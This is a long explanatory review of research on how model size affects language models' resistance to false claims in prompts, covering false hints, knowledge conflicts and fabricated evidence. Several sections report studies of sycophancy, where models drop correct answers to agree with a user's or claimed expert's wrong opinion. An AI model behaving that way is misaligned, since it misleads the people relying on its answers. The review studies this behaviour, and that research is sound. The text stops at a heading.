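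Comparing more sizes helps a little. Qwen2.5 has six sizes from 1.5B to 72B, each roughly double the last. Fitting a straight line through all six gaps would give a standard error of about 4.4 points for the total change from smallest to largest. The true change would have to be about 12 points for the test to detect it four times out of five, and that is more than the entire gap at 32B. Detecting a 5-point change between two sizes equally reliably would take about 2,000 facts per group, as many as the whole dataset contains.

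These estimates are probably somewhat pessimistic, because they treat each fact as a single pass or fail. If Xu and colleagues tested the same facts at every size, some of the variation between facts would also cancel out. But the smallest models probably had fewer than 233 facts per group. "No clear trend" fairly describes results like these, but the heading's claim that scaling "does not alter" the gap is too strong. Supporting it would require a margin of error on the trend narrow enough to rule out a meaningful change.

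### Rare facts and model size

Low-NCB facts also had lower popularity ratings than high-NCB facts, so they may largely be long-tail facts, which appear rarely in training text. Researchers have studied how model size affects performance on these facts for several years, although mostly without interference.

Smith and colleagues and Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, summarize two studies from 2022. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on a question was strongly correlated with the number of training documents containing the relevant entity. In BLOOM, a family of openly available models, accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Mallen and colleagues found that the knowledge stored in a model's parameters was reliable only for popular entities, and that models needed to look up facts about less popular ones.

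Li tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The tiers depend on which of six reference models answered a question correctly. For instance, a question is in tier 3 if Qwen3 32B answered it correctly and Qwen2.5 7B did not. The table shows how much accuracy rose, on average, with each tenfold increase in parameters.

| Tier | Smallest reference model that answered correctly | Gain per tenfold increase in parameters |
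| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen3 235B | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion parameters) | 22.4 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 7.7 points |
| 7 | None | 2.2 points |

The gains are largest for facts of medium difficulty. Even small models know most of the easiest facts, and almost no open model knows the hardest. This pattern is partly circular, because Li used models of increasing size to sort the questions. A question that a 7B model got wrong and a 32B model got right will tend to show a gain between those sizes. But most of the 93 models were not used to sort the questions, and Smith and colleagues, who measured topic frequency without using any model's answers, also found that both size and frequency mattered.

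Whether larger models close the gap on rare facts therefore depends on how rare the facts are. For every tenfold increase in model size, the gap between tiers 1 and 3 narrows by about 20 points, while the gap between tiers 3 and 7 widens by about 25. Accuracy on tier 3 is near zero for models below 1B parameters and reaches 97% in the largest open models. A tier 3 fact would be outside a very small model's pool, probably in a medium-sized model's low-NCB group, and possibly in a very large model's high-NCB group.

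Size seems to matter more for knowing such facts than for other abilities. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no detectable improvement over time at a given size, even though newer small models often match older large ones on general tests.

A model can also store a fact without being able to produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the preceding text from Wikipedia, and as recalled if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it without that text. From Gemma 3 1B to 27B, storage failures fell from 85% of facts to 23%, and recall failures made up a growing share of the errors. The paper concludes that scaling this family increased what the models stored but did not necessarily improve recall.

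The changing pool of stored facts also complicates this result. A model can only fail to recall a fact it has stored, and the 27B model had stored roughly five times as many facts as the 1B, presumably including many more obscure ones. It could be better at recalling every fact the 1B model had stored and still have more recall failures in total. Google also trained the 27B model on seven times as much text, so size may not be the only reason it stored more facts.

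### A weakness that recurs at every size

Xu and colleagues' reading is strongest if we accept that larger models may become more robust on any given fact. Every model they tested, from 1.5B to 72B, still had a group of facts that it answered with perfect consistency but lost more easily under interference, so increasing size did not remove this weakness. Selecting new facts for each model is the right way to test this claim, because people ask a large model about more obscure things than a small model can answer. These users can't tell from its consistent answers which ones are fragile, and it helps them little that the large model is more robust on the facts a 1.5B model knew.

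Results from very large models point to the same conclusion, though they concern recall, not resistance to interference. In Calderon and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Selection can't explain much of this 21-point gap, since the model had stored nearly all the facts in both groups.

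Smith and colleagues found a similar contrast in DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in their study, with 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. They estimate from their formula that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on dropout prevention, around 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has.

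## False statements in the prompt: evidence that larger models resist better

Xu and colleagues compared two groups of facts, and their results across model sizes don't show whether larger models keep more of their correct answers overall. Other researchers have tested this directly by putting a short false statement next to a question. In most of these experiments, the larger models in a family resist the false statement better, but the advantage depends on the wording of the prompt and on whether the smaller models could answer correctly without the false statement.

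### False hints in multiple-choice questions

Samsami and colleagues presented early evidence in 2024 that larger models better resist false statements in the prompt. They tested a smaller and a larger instruction-tuned model from each of four families on ten benchmarks (standard question sets), ranging from everyday common sense to graduate-level science. They put a false hint after the lettered options and recorded which letter the model rated most probable, so the models could not reason in writing.

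The table gives the relative drop for each model, averaged over the ten benchmarks and calculated from the accuracies in the paper's appendix.

| Family | Smaller model | Relative drop | Larger model | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 74% | 70B | 54% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | 86% | 9B | 70% |
| Phi-3 | Mini | 62% | Medium | 49% |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | 73% | Mixtral 8x22B | 63% |

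The larger model did better in all four families, but even the most resistant of the eight models lost about half its accuracy when given an unsupported hint. The gap between sizes was especially large for Llama on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, where accuracy fell from 68% to 14% for the 8B model and from 82% to 58% for the 70B model.

The trend is less uniform in the individual benchmarks. In 40 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model, the larger one resisted better in 32 and the smaller one in seven, with one tie. Four of the seven reversals come from LogiQA2, a logical reasoning test on which the larger model in every family had the bigger relative drop, and two more come from MathQA. Both tests require a model to work out the answer rather than recall it. Size may therefore help more with remembered facts than with answers a model has to derive, although two benchmarks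 are weak evidence for this.

Part of the larger model's advantage could also come from guessing less. A model that picks one of four letters at random is right a quarter of the time, but it is always wrong if it follows a false hint. Suppose each model can answer some questions without guessing and guesses evenly on the rest. On MMLU, Llama 8B would then answer about 57% of the questions without guessing, and Llama 70B about 76%. If the hint made only the guesses wrong, the relative drops in accuracy would be 16% and 7%. The measured drops were 79% and 29%, so the hint must also have changed correct answers that were not guesses, and far more of them for the smaller model.

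### Ignoring the prompt and memorizing the test

Samsami and colleagues repeated the test with true hints to check whether the larger models were ignoring hints. All eight models scored at least 92% on eight of the benchmarks, and between 81% and 100% on LogiQA2 and MathQA. Llama 70B's MMLU score rose from 82% to 99% with true hints, so the model was using the hints, yet it rejected most of the false ones.

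Llama 8B followed every hint on the very hard GPQA science questions, scoring 100% with true hints and 0% with false ones. Its accuracy without hints was only 36%, not far above chance, so relying on them was reasonable.

In a second control, the researchers told the models to choose a wrong answer on purpose, so a large fall in accuracy means that the model obeyed. Larger models generally obeyed better. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 82% to 18% for Llama 70B, but only from 68% to 43% for Llama 8B. The Gemma family was the exception. Gemma 9B mostly disregarded the instruction, and its accuracy on ARC, a school science test, rose from 58% to 69%. Gemma 9B still resisted false hints better than Gemma 2B, so resisting false hints and following instructions don't always improve together.

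The third control checked for memorization, since MMLU is public and a large model may have seen the test questions and answers in training. The researchers deleted the questions and left only the answer options. Every model except Gemma 2B still scored above the 25% expected from guessing, with Llama 70B at 45%. They then compared a Llama 8B model that they had trained on the test questions with DCLM-7B, which had never seen them. Both scored above chance without the questions, presumably because some options are implausible even when read alone.

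This result shows that a score above chance doesn't prove memorization, but it does little to address the original concern. A more direct test would be to give false hints to the model trained on the test questions and see whether it changes its answers less often. The researchers accept that memorization may contribute to the larger models' resistance.

The design also can't show whether resistance grows steadily with size or jumps at some point, because it includes only two sizes per family. If size had no effect, the larger model would still come out ahead in all four families by chance one time in 16. Size isn't the only difference between Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x22B, since the first is a dense model and the second is a mixture-of-experts model. Multiple-choice tests also don't show how a model handles a false claim when it writes its own answer.

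The paper includes a few written answers as examples. One question asks how long the sorting method Heapsort takes in the worst case. The hint correctly states that the first stage takes linear time, but wrongly states that this stage dominates the total. Both Llama models answered correctly without the hint. With it, the 8B model switched to a wrong answer and justified it, while the 70B model worked through both stages and kept its correct answer.

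### The pull of a word in the prompt

*Better and Worse with Scale* also tests models of intermediate size. It measures contextual entrainment, a term that *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) introduced for the effect in which a model gives a word a higher score merely because it appeared in the prompt. The measurements cover seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and six Pythia models.

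The score in question is the logit, the raw number that a model assigns to each possible next token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. If $\ell(t \mid \text{context})$ is the logit of token *t* after some context and $\ell(t \mid \varnothing)$ is its logit without the context, the entrainment of *t* is the difference:

$$\Delta_t = \ell(t \mid \text{context}) - \ell(t \mid \varnothing)$$

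The researchers put one of four kinds of context before incomplete sentences such as "The capital of Germany is", where the right answer is Berlin, and measured how much the context raised the logit of a wrong word. The figures below are for Cerebras-GPT, averaged over 47 types of fact.

| Context | Example | Wrong word | Pull at 111M | Pull at 13B | Exponent *b* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
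| False claim | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 |
| Related true statement | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | Paris | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.14 |
| Irrelevant true statement | "The water is warm." | warm | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.09 |
| Random word | "Calculator." | Calculator | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 |

As models grow, false claims and related statements in the prompt influence them less, while irrelevant statements and random words influence them more. Pythia models also follow this pattern. From 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the influence of a false claim fell from 4.85 to 2.06, while that of a random word rose from 1.68 to 2.78.

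The exponents in the last column come from fitting a power law, where *N* is the number of parameters and *a* and *b* are constants:

$$E(N) = aN^b$$

On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope *b*. Doubling *N* multiplies the pull by $2^b$. For false claims, this factor is $2^{-0.33} \approx 0.80$, so each doubling reduces the pull by about 20%. The 95% confidence interval for *b* corresponds to a reduction of 14% to 26%. For random words, each doubling increases the pull by about 16%.

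Each doubling of the parameter count removes a fifth of the remaining pull, so the pull shrinks but never reaches zero. Halving it takes about eight times as many parameters, and cutting it to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many.

However, this is a property of the formula, and results from seven models can't establish that it holds at larger sizes. The pull of false claims was almost flat over the three largest Cerebras-GPT models, at 2.46, 2.77 and 2.30, but in Pythia it was still falling at 12B.

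To explain the split, the researchers suggest that larger models get better both at copying words from the prompt and at filtering out content that conflicts with what they have stored. On this account, a false claim triggers both processes, and filtering increasingly outweighs copying as models grow. "Calculator" makes no claim that a model could reject, so it triggers only copying. Much of the influence that a false claim still has on a 13B model may therefore come from copying. The explanation fits the four trends, but the researchers did not look inside the models for the two processes.

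### What the logits mean for answers

Comparing logits across models of different sizes needs some care. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the logit of one word means little in isolation. The difference between two words' logits has the same meaning in every model, because it fixes the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\frac{p(\text{Berlin})}{p(\text{Munich})} = e^{\,\ell(\text{Berlin}) - \ell(\text{Munich})}$$

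A lead of 1 makes Berlin about 2.7 times as probable as Munich in a model of any size. It is therefore safer to measure how much a false claim changes the right answer's lead over the false one.

In the smallest Cerebras-GPT model (111M parameters), the right answer was ahead by 0.97 in log-odds on average without the false claim and behind by 5.53 with it. In the largest (13B), it was ahead by 2.10 without the claim and still ahead by 1.03 with it. The claim therefore divided the typical odds in favour of the right answer by about 665 in the smallest model and by about 3 in the largest. Nearly all of the improvement came between 111M and 1.3B, as the shift in log-odds fell from 6.50 to 1.11. At 13B it was 1.07.

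The single-word figures also exaggerate the trend somewhat. Without any context, the larger Cerebras-GPT models already gave the false answer a higher logit (6.19 at 13B, against 3.65 at 111M), perhaps because they had learned that Munich is a German city. This difference accounts for about a third of the drop in pull from 9.69 to 2.30.

How much a given pull matters depends on the lead that the right answer had to begin with. The 13B model was the only one in the Cerebras-GPT family where the right answer stayed ahead on average after a false claim. In Pythia it stayed ahead at every size, by 0.90 at 410M and by 4.14 at 12B. (The Pythia averages in the paper do not subtract exactly, but the right answer leads on either calculation.)

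Random words get a bigger boost in larger models, but this is fairly harmless for the same reason. After a random word, the right answer led by 5.54 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and by 8.24 in the largest, the 13B model. So although the 13B model gave "Calculator" a bigger boost, it was even less likely than the smallest model to name it as the capital of Germany. The paper's abstract describes the largest models as "twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens", which is true of the boost but not of the risk of a wrong answer.

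These are small base models by current standards, without instruction tuning. The larger Cerebras-GPT models were also trained on more text than the smaller ones. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so the Pythia exponent of −0.26, or about 16% less pull per doubling in size, is probably the better estimate of the effect of size alone.

### Stored facts against supplied statements

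Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They counted how often each model gave the remembered answer and how often it gave the one in the prompt.

Larger models gave the remembered answer more often. Over all models and six kinds of fact, the rank correlation with parameter count was 0.53, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering by size. Families differed widely, with average correlations of 0.85 in the Qwen3 base models, 0.50 in Pythia and 0.20 in GPT-2.

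Some of the larger models' advantage comes from knowing more facts, not from resisting better. Pythia models up to 2.8B could not name the author of any book in the test even without interference, so they had no remembered answer for the interference to displace. The correlation with size was about 0.8 for books, athletes' sports, company founders and company headquarters. It was only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which models of about 1.4B and larger mostly knew. Fouilhé and colleagues do not report a correlation for only the facts that every model could recall.

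The results of their negation experiment are harder to explain by knowledge alone. They changed the first sentence to "The capital of Poland is not London." A reader who understands this has no reason to answer London. Pythia 160M preferred the named city over the real capital in 96% of cases after the original sentence and in 97% after the negated one, so adding "not" didn't help. In Pythia 12B the share fell from 51% to 9%. Apparently only the larger model responded to what the sentence said about the city rather than just to the city's name, which fits the idea that filtering by meaning improves with size.

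The advantage of larger models is easy to remove. When the researchers stated the false capital twice in a row, every Pythia model preferred it in 85% to 97% of cases. In the 14B Qwen3 base model, a fluent passage supporting the false claim raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 40% to 96%.

The wording of the question mattered just as much. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B almost never preferred the remembered capital with the standard question, but did so 95% of the time when the question became "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Across the Pythia family, the difference between the most and least favourable wordings grew from 23 points at 160M to 90 points at 12B, so a size trend measured with one wording could look quite different with another.

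Instruction tuning also had inconsistent effects. It made Ministral-3 models give the remembered answer more often, by 21 points on average, and Qwen3 models less often, by 13 points. The researchers prompted all models without the usual chat formatting, so the tuned models may behave differently in ordinary use.

By contrast, *ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that in each of four model families, larger models kept their original answer less often when shown conflicting evidence. The study tested twelve models and, unlike Fouilhé's team, used only questions that a model could already answer. The model then saw two documents in random order, one that agreed with its answer and one that contradicted it. In Llama 2, the share of answers kept fell by about 5 points from 7B to 13B and by another 6 points from 13B to 70B. The larger models also gave more weight to whichever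 document came last. When the contradicting document came last, Llama 2 7B kept its answer in 56% of cases and Llama 2 70B in 39%.

The decline in the Llama 2 figures does not establish that larger models are more gullible when they read documents, because Su and colleagues average the figures over three kinds of conflict, and only one was plain misinformation. In another, the document described a change set in the future, such as Elon Musk running Google in 2035. In the third, it described a different person or thing with the same name. A model that switches its answer after reading either of these kinds of document may have understood it correctly, so it is unclear how much of the decline is a loss of truthfulness.

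### When resisting is right

Researchers disagree on whether ignoring the prompt is desirable. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) reported that larger models tend to ignore false answers in the supplied text, and treated this as a lack of control. *Context-DPO* (2024) reported that Llama 2 13B follows supplied text less often than the 7B model, and likewise treated this as a loss of faithfulness. The main reason for this view is that some systems are meant to answer from documents. For example, a company that updates its price list wants its assistant to quote the new prices, whatever the model learned in training.

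*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores a model as correct when it gives the answer in the supplied text, even when that text is false. Larger models generally made better use of the text on realistic questions with Wikipedia passages and on fact-checking with evidence from the web. On short false statements such as "Barack Obama was born in France", larger models followed the text less, and the researchers call them "stubborn". Samsami and colleagues would count this behaviour as resilience.

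Instructions can determine whether the right answer should come from the supplied document or from stored knowledge, but models do not always follow them. *Task Matters* (2025) tested both kinds of task and found that models did worse on each when the two sources conflicted. Their answers shifted towards stored knowledge when they should have used the document, and towards the document when they should have ignored it.

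Where the prompt gives no instruction, Bayes' theorem offers a standard. Let *B* be the answer a model favours and *A* the answer in a hint:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{hint})}{P(B \mid \text{hint})} = \frac{P(\text{hint} \mid A)}{P(\text{hint} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The last ratio is the model's odds before the hint, and the ratio before it measures the hint's strength as evidence. Suppose a question has four options and hints are right 90% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the three wrong options. A hint naming *A* is then 27 times as likely if *A* is right as if *B* is right (90% against 3.3%).

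Now take two models that both favour *B*. One gives it a probability of 60% and splits the rest evenly among the other options. After the hint, it should favour *A* by 6 to 1. The other gives *B* a probability of 99%, and after the same hint it should still favour *B* by 11 to 1. Both models give the hint the same weight, and both responses are justified. A larger model may therefore resist false hints better only because it is more confident in its answers, without being any better at judging sources.

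A stubborn model would keep its answer even when the evidence was strong enough to outweigh its prior confidence. To detect stubbornness, researchers would have to vary the reliability of the evidence and check whether the model's answers change with it. The true and false hints in the multiple-choice experiment had the same wording, so a model could tell them apart only if it already knew the answer.

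In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured how closely belief updates follow the theorem in base models from five families, with up to about 14 billion parameters. In one example, a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers" and then names a favourite author. The researchers used separate prompts to measure how probable the model found Jane Austen relative to William Shakespeare before the remark, how probable it found the remark for a fan of each author, and how probable it found each author after the remark. By Bayes' theorem, the first two measurements determine what the third should be.

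The expected and actual changes matched more closely in larger models. Their correlation rose from 0.67 in Qwen2.5 3B to 0.74 in Qwen2.5 14B, and across all the models it closely tracked the logarithm of the parameter count (*r* = 0.91). But every model changed less than its own probabilities implied it should. For each unit of expected change, Qwen2.5 3B changed by 0.39 and Qwen2.5 14B by 0.48.

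Larger models can thus respond more to evidence and still resist false claims better, because an unsupported claim is weak evidence against something a model is sure of. But Imran and colleagues tested only whether a model's probabilities were consistent with one another. A model that wrongly considered conspiracy forums reliable could follow Bayes' theorem perfectly and still end up believing falsehoods. The study's examples also concern matters such as a speaker's taste in books, where the model has no firm knowledge for a false claim to contradict.

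*When Context Misleads* describes a case where following the prompt well leads larger models to wrong answers. Its prompts present a pseudoscientific rule and several worked examples that apply it, then ask a question to which the rule gives a false answer. The prompt doesn't state that the rule is wrong, but the wording contains clues, such as a mention that it is someone's personal theory. From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B, the base models' score on ordinary learning from examples rose from 45% to 72%. Among answers that matched either the facts or the false rule, the share that matched the facts fell from 28% to 24%.

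The decline is small, and "no improvement" may be the safer description. The worked examples misled the models most. Removing them raised the share of factual answers by 30 points on average, while removing only the statement of the rule raised it by 8. Base models continue patterns, and larger ones do so more accurately, which may cancel out any benefit from greater knowledge. A prompt full of examples could also be read as a request to apply the rule, but the researchers count doing so as an error because their questions ask about the real world.

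### More resistance with the same gap

These gains are consistent with the roughly constant gap between high-NCB and low-NCB facts, since larger models can lose fewer correct answers on both kinds of fact.

Fouilhé and colleagues provide a real example, although they grouped facts by frequency rather than by NCB. They sorted countries into ten groups by how often each country's name occurs in ordinary text, a rough proxy for how often it appeared in the models' training data. The table shows how often models gave the capital they had learned in training despite a false one in the prompt. The overall figure is the average of the ten groups.

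| Model | All countries | Rarest tenth | Most frequent tenth | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1.4B | 39% | 11% | 67% | 56 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64% | 18% | 80% | 62 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 34% | 10% | 65% | 55 |
| Pythia 12B | 44% | 11% | 75% | 64 |
| Qwen3-Base 4B | 21% | 2% | 66% | 64 |
| Qwen3-Base 8B | 23% | 9% | 41% | 33 |
| Qwen3-Base 14B | 28% | 25% | 24% | −1 |

From Pythia 1.4B to 2.8B, overall resistance rose by 25 points while the gap grew by only 6. Across all four Pythia models, overall resistance ranged from 34% to 64%, but the gap stayed between 55 and 64 points. The 2.8B model was also more resistant than the 12B, even though the average pull of a false claim on the logits fell steadily with model size. Average logits can therefore change smoothly with size while answers change unevenly.

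In the Qwen3 base models, the gap between rare and best-known facts disappeared at 14B, mostly because results on the best-known facts got worse. From 4B to 14B, results for the most frequent countries fell from 66% to 24%, while those for rare facts rose from 2% to 25%.

These groups include capitals that a model may not have known, probably more often for the rare countries, so the gaps are not directly comparable with those for facts that a model always gets right. Still, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examined five models in situations where the prompt and the stored answer openly compete, and all five were less likely to follow the prompt when the fact was better known. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity lowered the odds of following the prompt by 31% to 40%.

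## Social pressure, authority and persuasive evidence: mixed and reversed trends with size

A false hint names a wrong answer without giving any reason to accept it. Real users often go further by stating their beliefs, disputing the model's sources, citing experts or supplying their own evidence. Some researchers who tested models against this kind of pressure found that larger models resist it better, some found no steady trend, and some found that larger models give in more. Several of these reversals look weaker given what the tests measured, and the best-known one comes from questions that had no correct answer.

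### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Early evidence suggested that it increases with model size. Perez and colleagues (2022) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that larger ones repeated a user's views more often. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues found the same in Google's PaLM models. Agreement rose by 19.8% from 8B to 62B and by another 10.0% from 62B to 540B. Instruction tuning alone raised it by 26.0% in the 8B model.

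These questions asked for opinions on topics such as politics and philosophy, so agreeing with the user was not a factual error. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's views. They also tested plainly false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All the tuned models except the smallest rejected nearly every sum when no user endorsed it, but models of every size tended to agree when a user endorsed the sum.

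In the newest comparison of model sizes, larger models were better at resisting incorrect opinions on factual questions. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put 42,608 short questions, mostly trivia and school science, to 14 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They asked each question alone, then with a correct or an incorrect opinion in 21 different wordings. Every model was less accurate after incorrect opinions, but larger models lost fewer of the answers they had got right alone. Most of the improvement came between 1B and 10B, with little beyond that. The changing pool of facts may again explain part of this plateau, since larger models get more of the hard questions right alone, and the models gave way most often on hard questions.

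In most families, though not Mistral, the larger models were also more likely to accept a correct suggestion after first answering wrongly, so they were not simply ignoring the user. When the user instead suggested another wrong answer, larger models were not consistently better at correcting their own errors.

Wording made a large difference. Presenting the opinion as shared ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?") did the most damage, lowering average accuracy from 57% to 28%. Seo and colleagues note that this wording may lead a model to continue the user's text instead of giving its own answer. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert in the field lowered accuracy by 16 points. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points depending on whether users called themselves experts or told the model not to let them down.

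Some of the incorrect opinions were also debatable. For questions such as what sort of creature a water moccasin is, the supposedly wrong opinion sometimes named a broader or narrower category, such as reptile instead of snake. On the water moccasin question, 84% of responses switched from correct to incorrect.

### A user who disputes the evidence

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested how 19 models respond when a user disputes evidence already in the prompt. It used 770 claims from two US National Climate Assessments, official reports in which experts rate their confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low. The models had to choose the experts' rating.

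The researchers varied how much material the models received:

- the claim alone
- the claim and a summary of the evidence for it
- the claim, the evidence and a description of research gaps
- all of this and the experts' explanation of their confidence

They combined each amount of material with four kinds of prompt. The neutral prompt only asked for the rating. In the direct prompt, the user claimed to know the field and stated a wrong rating. In the sceptical prompt, the user asked whether the model was overestimating, and in the authority prompt, the user said that several researchers favoured the wrong rating. The user's rating was always at the opposite end of the scale from the correct one, so a model that always followed the user would score 0%.

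The table shows accuracy under the authority prompt when models saw only the claim.

| Family | Size | Accuracy under authority pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M | 54.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32B | 36% |

Koneru and colleagues conclude that robustness does not rise steadily with size and that some small and middle-sized models are especially sensitive to pressure. The smallest Gemma model (270M) looks the most robust in the table, and it scored 54.2% with the neutral prompt. But the experts rated 53.9% of the claims "high", so a model that always gave this answer would score about 54% with or without pressure. The 270M model probably did something close to this. If it is excluded, the accuracies in the table never fall as size increases. However, the researchers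 also report uneven trends when models had all the material, so this one model does not explain the whole finding.

The share of "high" ratings also matters for the other models. With only the claim and no pressure, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.5% and Mistral-7B 52.9%, slightly worse than if they had always answered "high". They knew little about the ratings, so deferring to a user who cites researchers is not clearly a mistake. All three pressure prompts also end by asking the model to rate the claim "accordingly", and a model may obey this request without treating the user's rating as true.

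The condition with all the material tests truthfulness better, because the experts' explanation largely reveals the right answer. With it, accuracy under authority pressure rose to 47.3% for Gemma-3-12B, 56.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 66.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. Partial evidence had less consistent effects. Adding the evidence summary and the research gaps lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy from 26.9% to 11.7%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 7.4% to 29.2%. Describing what scientists do not know may make some models more likely to accept a user's doubts.

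A model's apparent certainty did not predict its robustness. Gemma-3-4B, which scored 0% in the table, concentrated its probability on neighbouring ratings about as tightly as Qwen2.5-32B did.

### Errors planted in a chain of reasoning

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first part of a solution to a school maths problem, altered in one of five ways, and asked them to finish it. The researchers tested each kind of alteration on 100 problems. One replaced the result of a calculation with a wrong number. Another, which they call sycophancy, kept the correct calculation but added a sentence saying that the problem's author believes a different result.

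They define robustness as accuracy with the altered steps divided by accuracy with the original ones, so a score of 1 means no loss. They then fitted a straight line for each kind of alteration, where *P* is the number of parameters in billions:

$$\text{robustness} = a + b \log_{10} P$$

The intercept *a* is the fitted robustness at 1 billion parameters, and the slope *b* is the gain for each tenfold increase in size. For mathematical errors, *a* is 0.415 and *b* is 0.194. For sycophancy, *a* is 0.916 and *b* is 0.026. The lines give these values:

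| Parameters | Mathematical errors | Sycophancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 billion | 0.609 | 0.942 |
| 100 billion | 0.803 | 0.968 |
| 1 trillion | 0.997 | 0.994 |

The slope for mathematical errors is more than seven times as steep as the slope for sycophancy, but robustness to sycophancy had little room to rise. Proportionally, size helps about equally with both. From 10 to 100 billion parameters, the fitted loss falls by about half in each case, from 39% to 20% for mathematical errors and from 5.8% to 3.2% for sycophancy.

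The lines don't show the effect of size within a family, because Aravindan and Kejriwal pooled models from seven developers. Five of the models have about 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the other eight have at least 109 billion by published counts or the researchers' estimates, so each line mostly reflects the difference between these two groups. The sizes of four closed models are guesses, ranging from 500 billion to 2 trillion parameters. Still, the three Mistral models follow the same pattern. Their robustness to mathematical errors was 0.275 at 3B, 0.704 at 8B and 0.918 at 675B, while their robustness to sycophancy was 0.919, 0.980 and 0.990.

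The scores for sycophancy are also high partly because the test was easy. The correct calculation stayed in the prompt, and the false one was often absurd. In one problem, the author supposedly thinks that three quarters of 4,000 is −8,528. Such a claim can still lead a model to a wrong answer even if the model does not adopt it. After reading that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B reinterpreted a problem about a daily increase in squats and answered 60 instead of 45.

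### Fabricated evidence

A plausible argument for a wrong answer hurts a model's performance more than a weak suggestion does. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that wrong justifications taken from another model's real mistakes lowered performance by 34% on average, compared with 11% and 7% for two other kinds of suggestion.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested a more elaborate kind of false support. They distorted real news stories into 4,800 false claims and used an AI model to write and revise evidence until it seemed credible. Seven models then rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with one model counted twice because it was tested with reasoning on and off. The table averages the ratings over three levels of difficulty, and the rise was calculated before rounding.

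| Model | Without evidence | With fabricated evidence | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.64 | 3.42 | 1.78 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.21 | 3.58 | 1.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.66 | 3.08 | 1.42 |
| GPT-5 | 1.61 | 3.47 | 1.86 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 1.81 | 2.97 | 1.15 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.89 |

When given fabricated evidence, Qwen2.5-72B rated false claims on average 4.8% higher than the 32B model did, which Wan and colleagues describe as inverse scaling of robustness. But the 72B model was already more credulous without the evidence, and the evidence raised its ratings less than it raised the 32B model's. Two models are also too few to establish a trend with size.

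The result for reasoning is stronger. Without evidence, Qwen-turbo gave slightly lower ratings with reasoning than without it, but with evidence, reasoning made its ratings much higher. The researchers suggest that reasoning leads a model to build on the premises it is given and to prioritize their consistency over its stored knowledge. This result compares two modes of one model, so it doesn't directly test the effect of size.

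Believing the evidence was also sometimes reasonable. Human experts judged 89.5% of the examples they reviewed to be credible, and the subtlest claims differed only slightly from the original news stories. A model that had not learned about an event in training had little basis for rejecting such a claim.

### Use of context, tuning and ceiling effects

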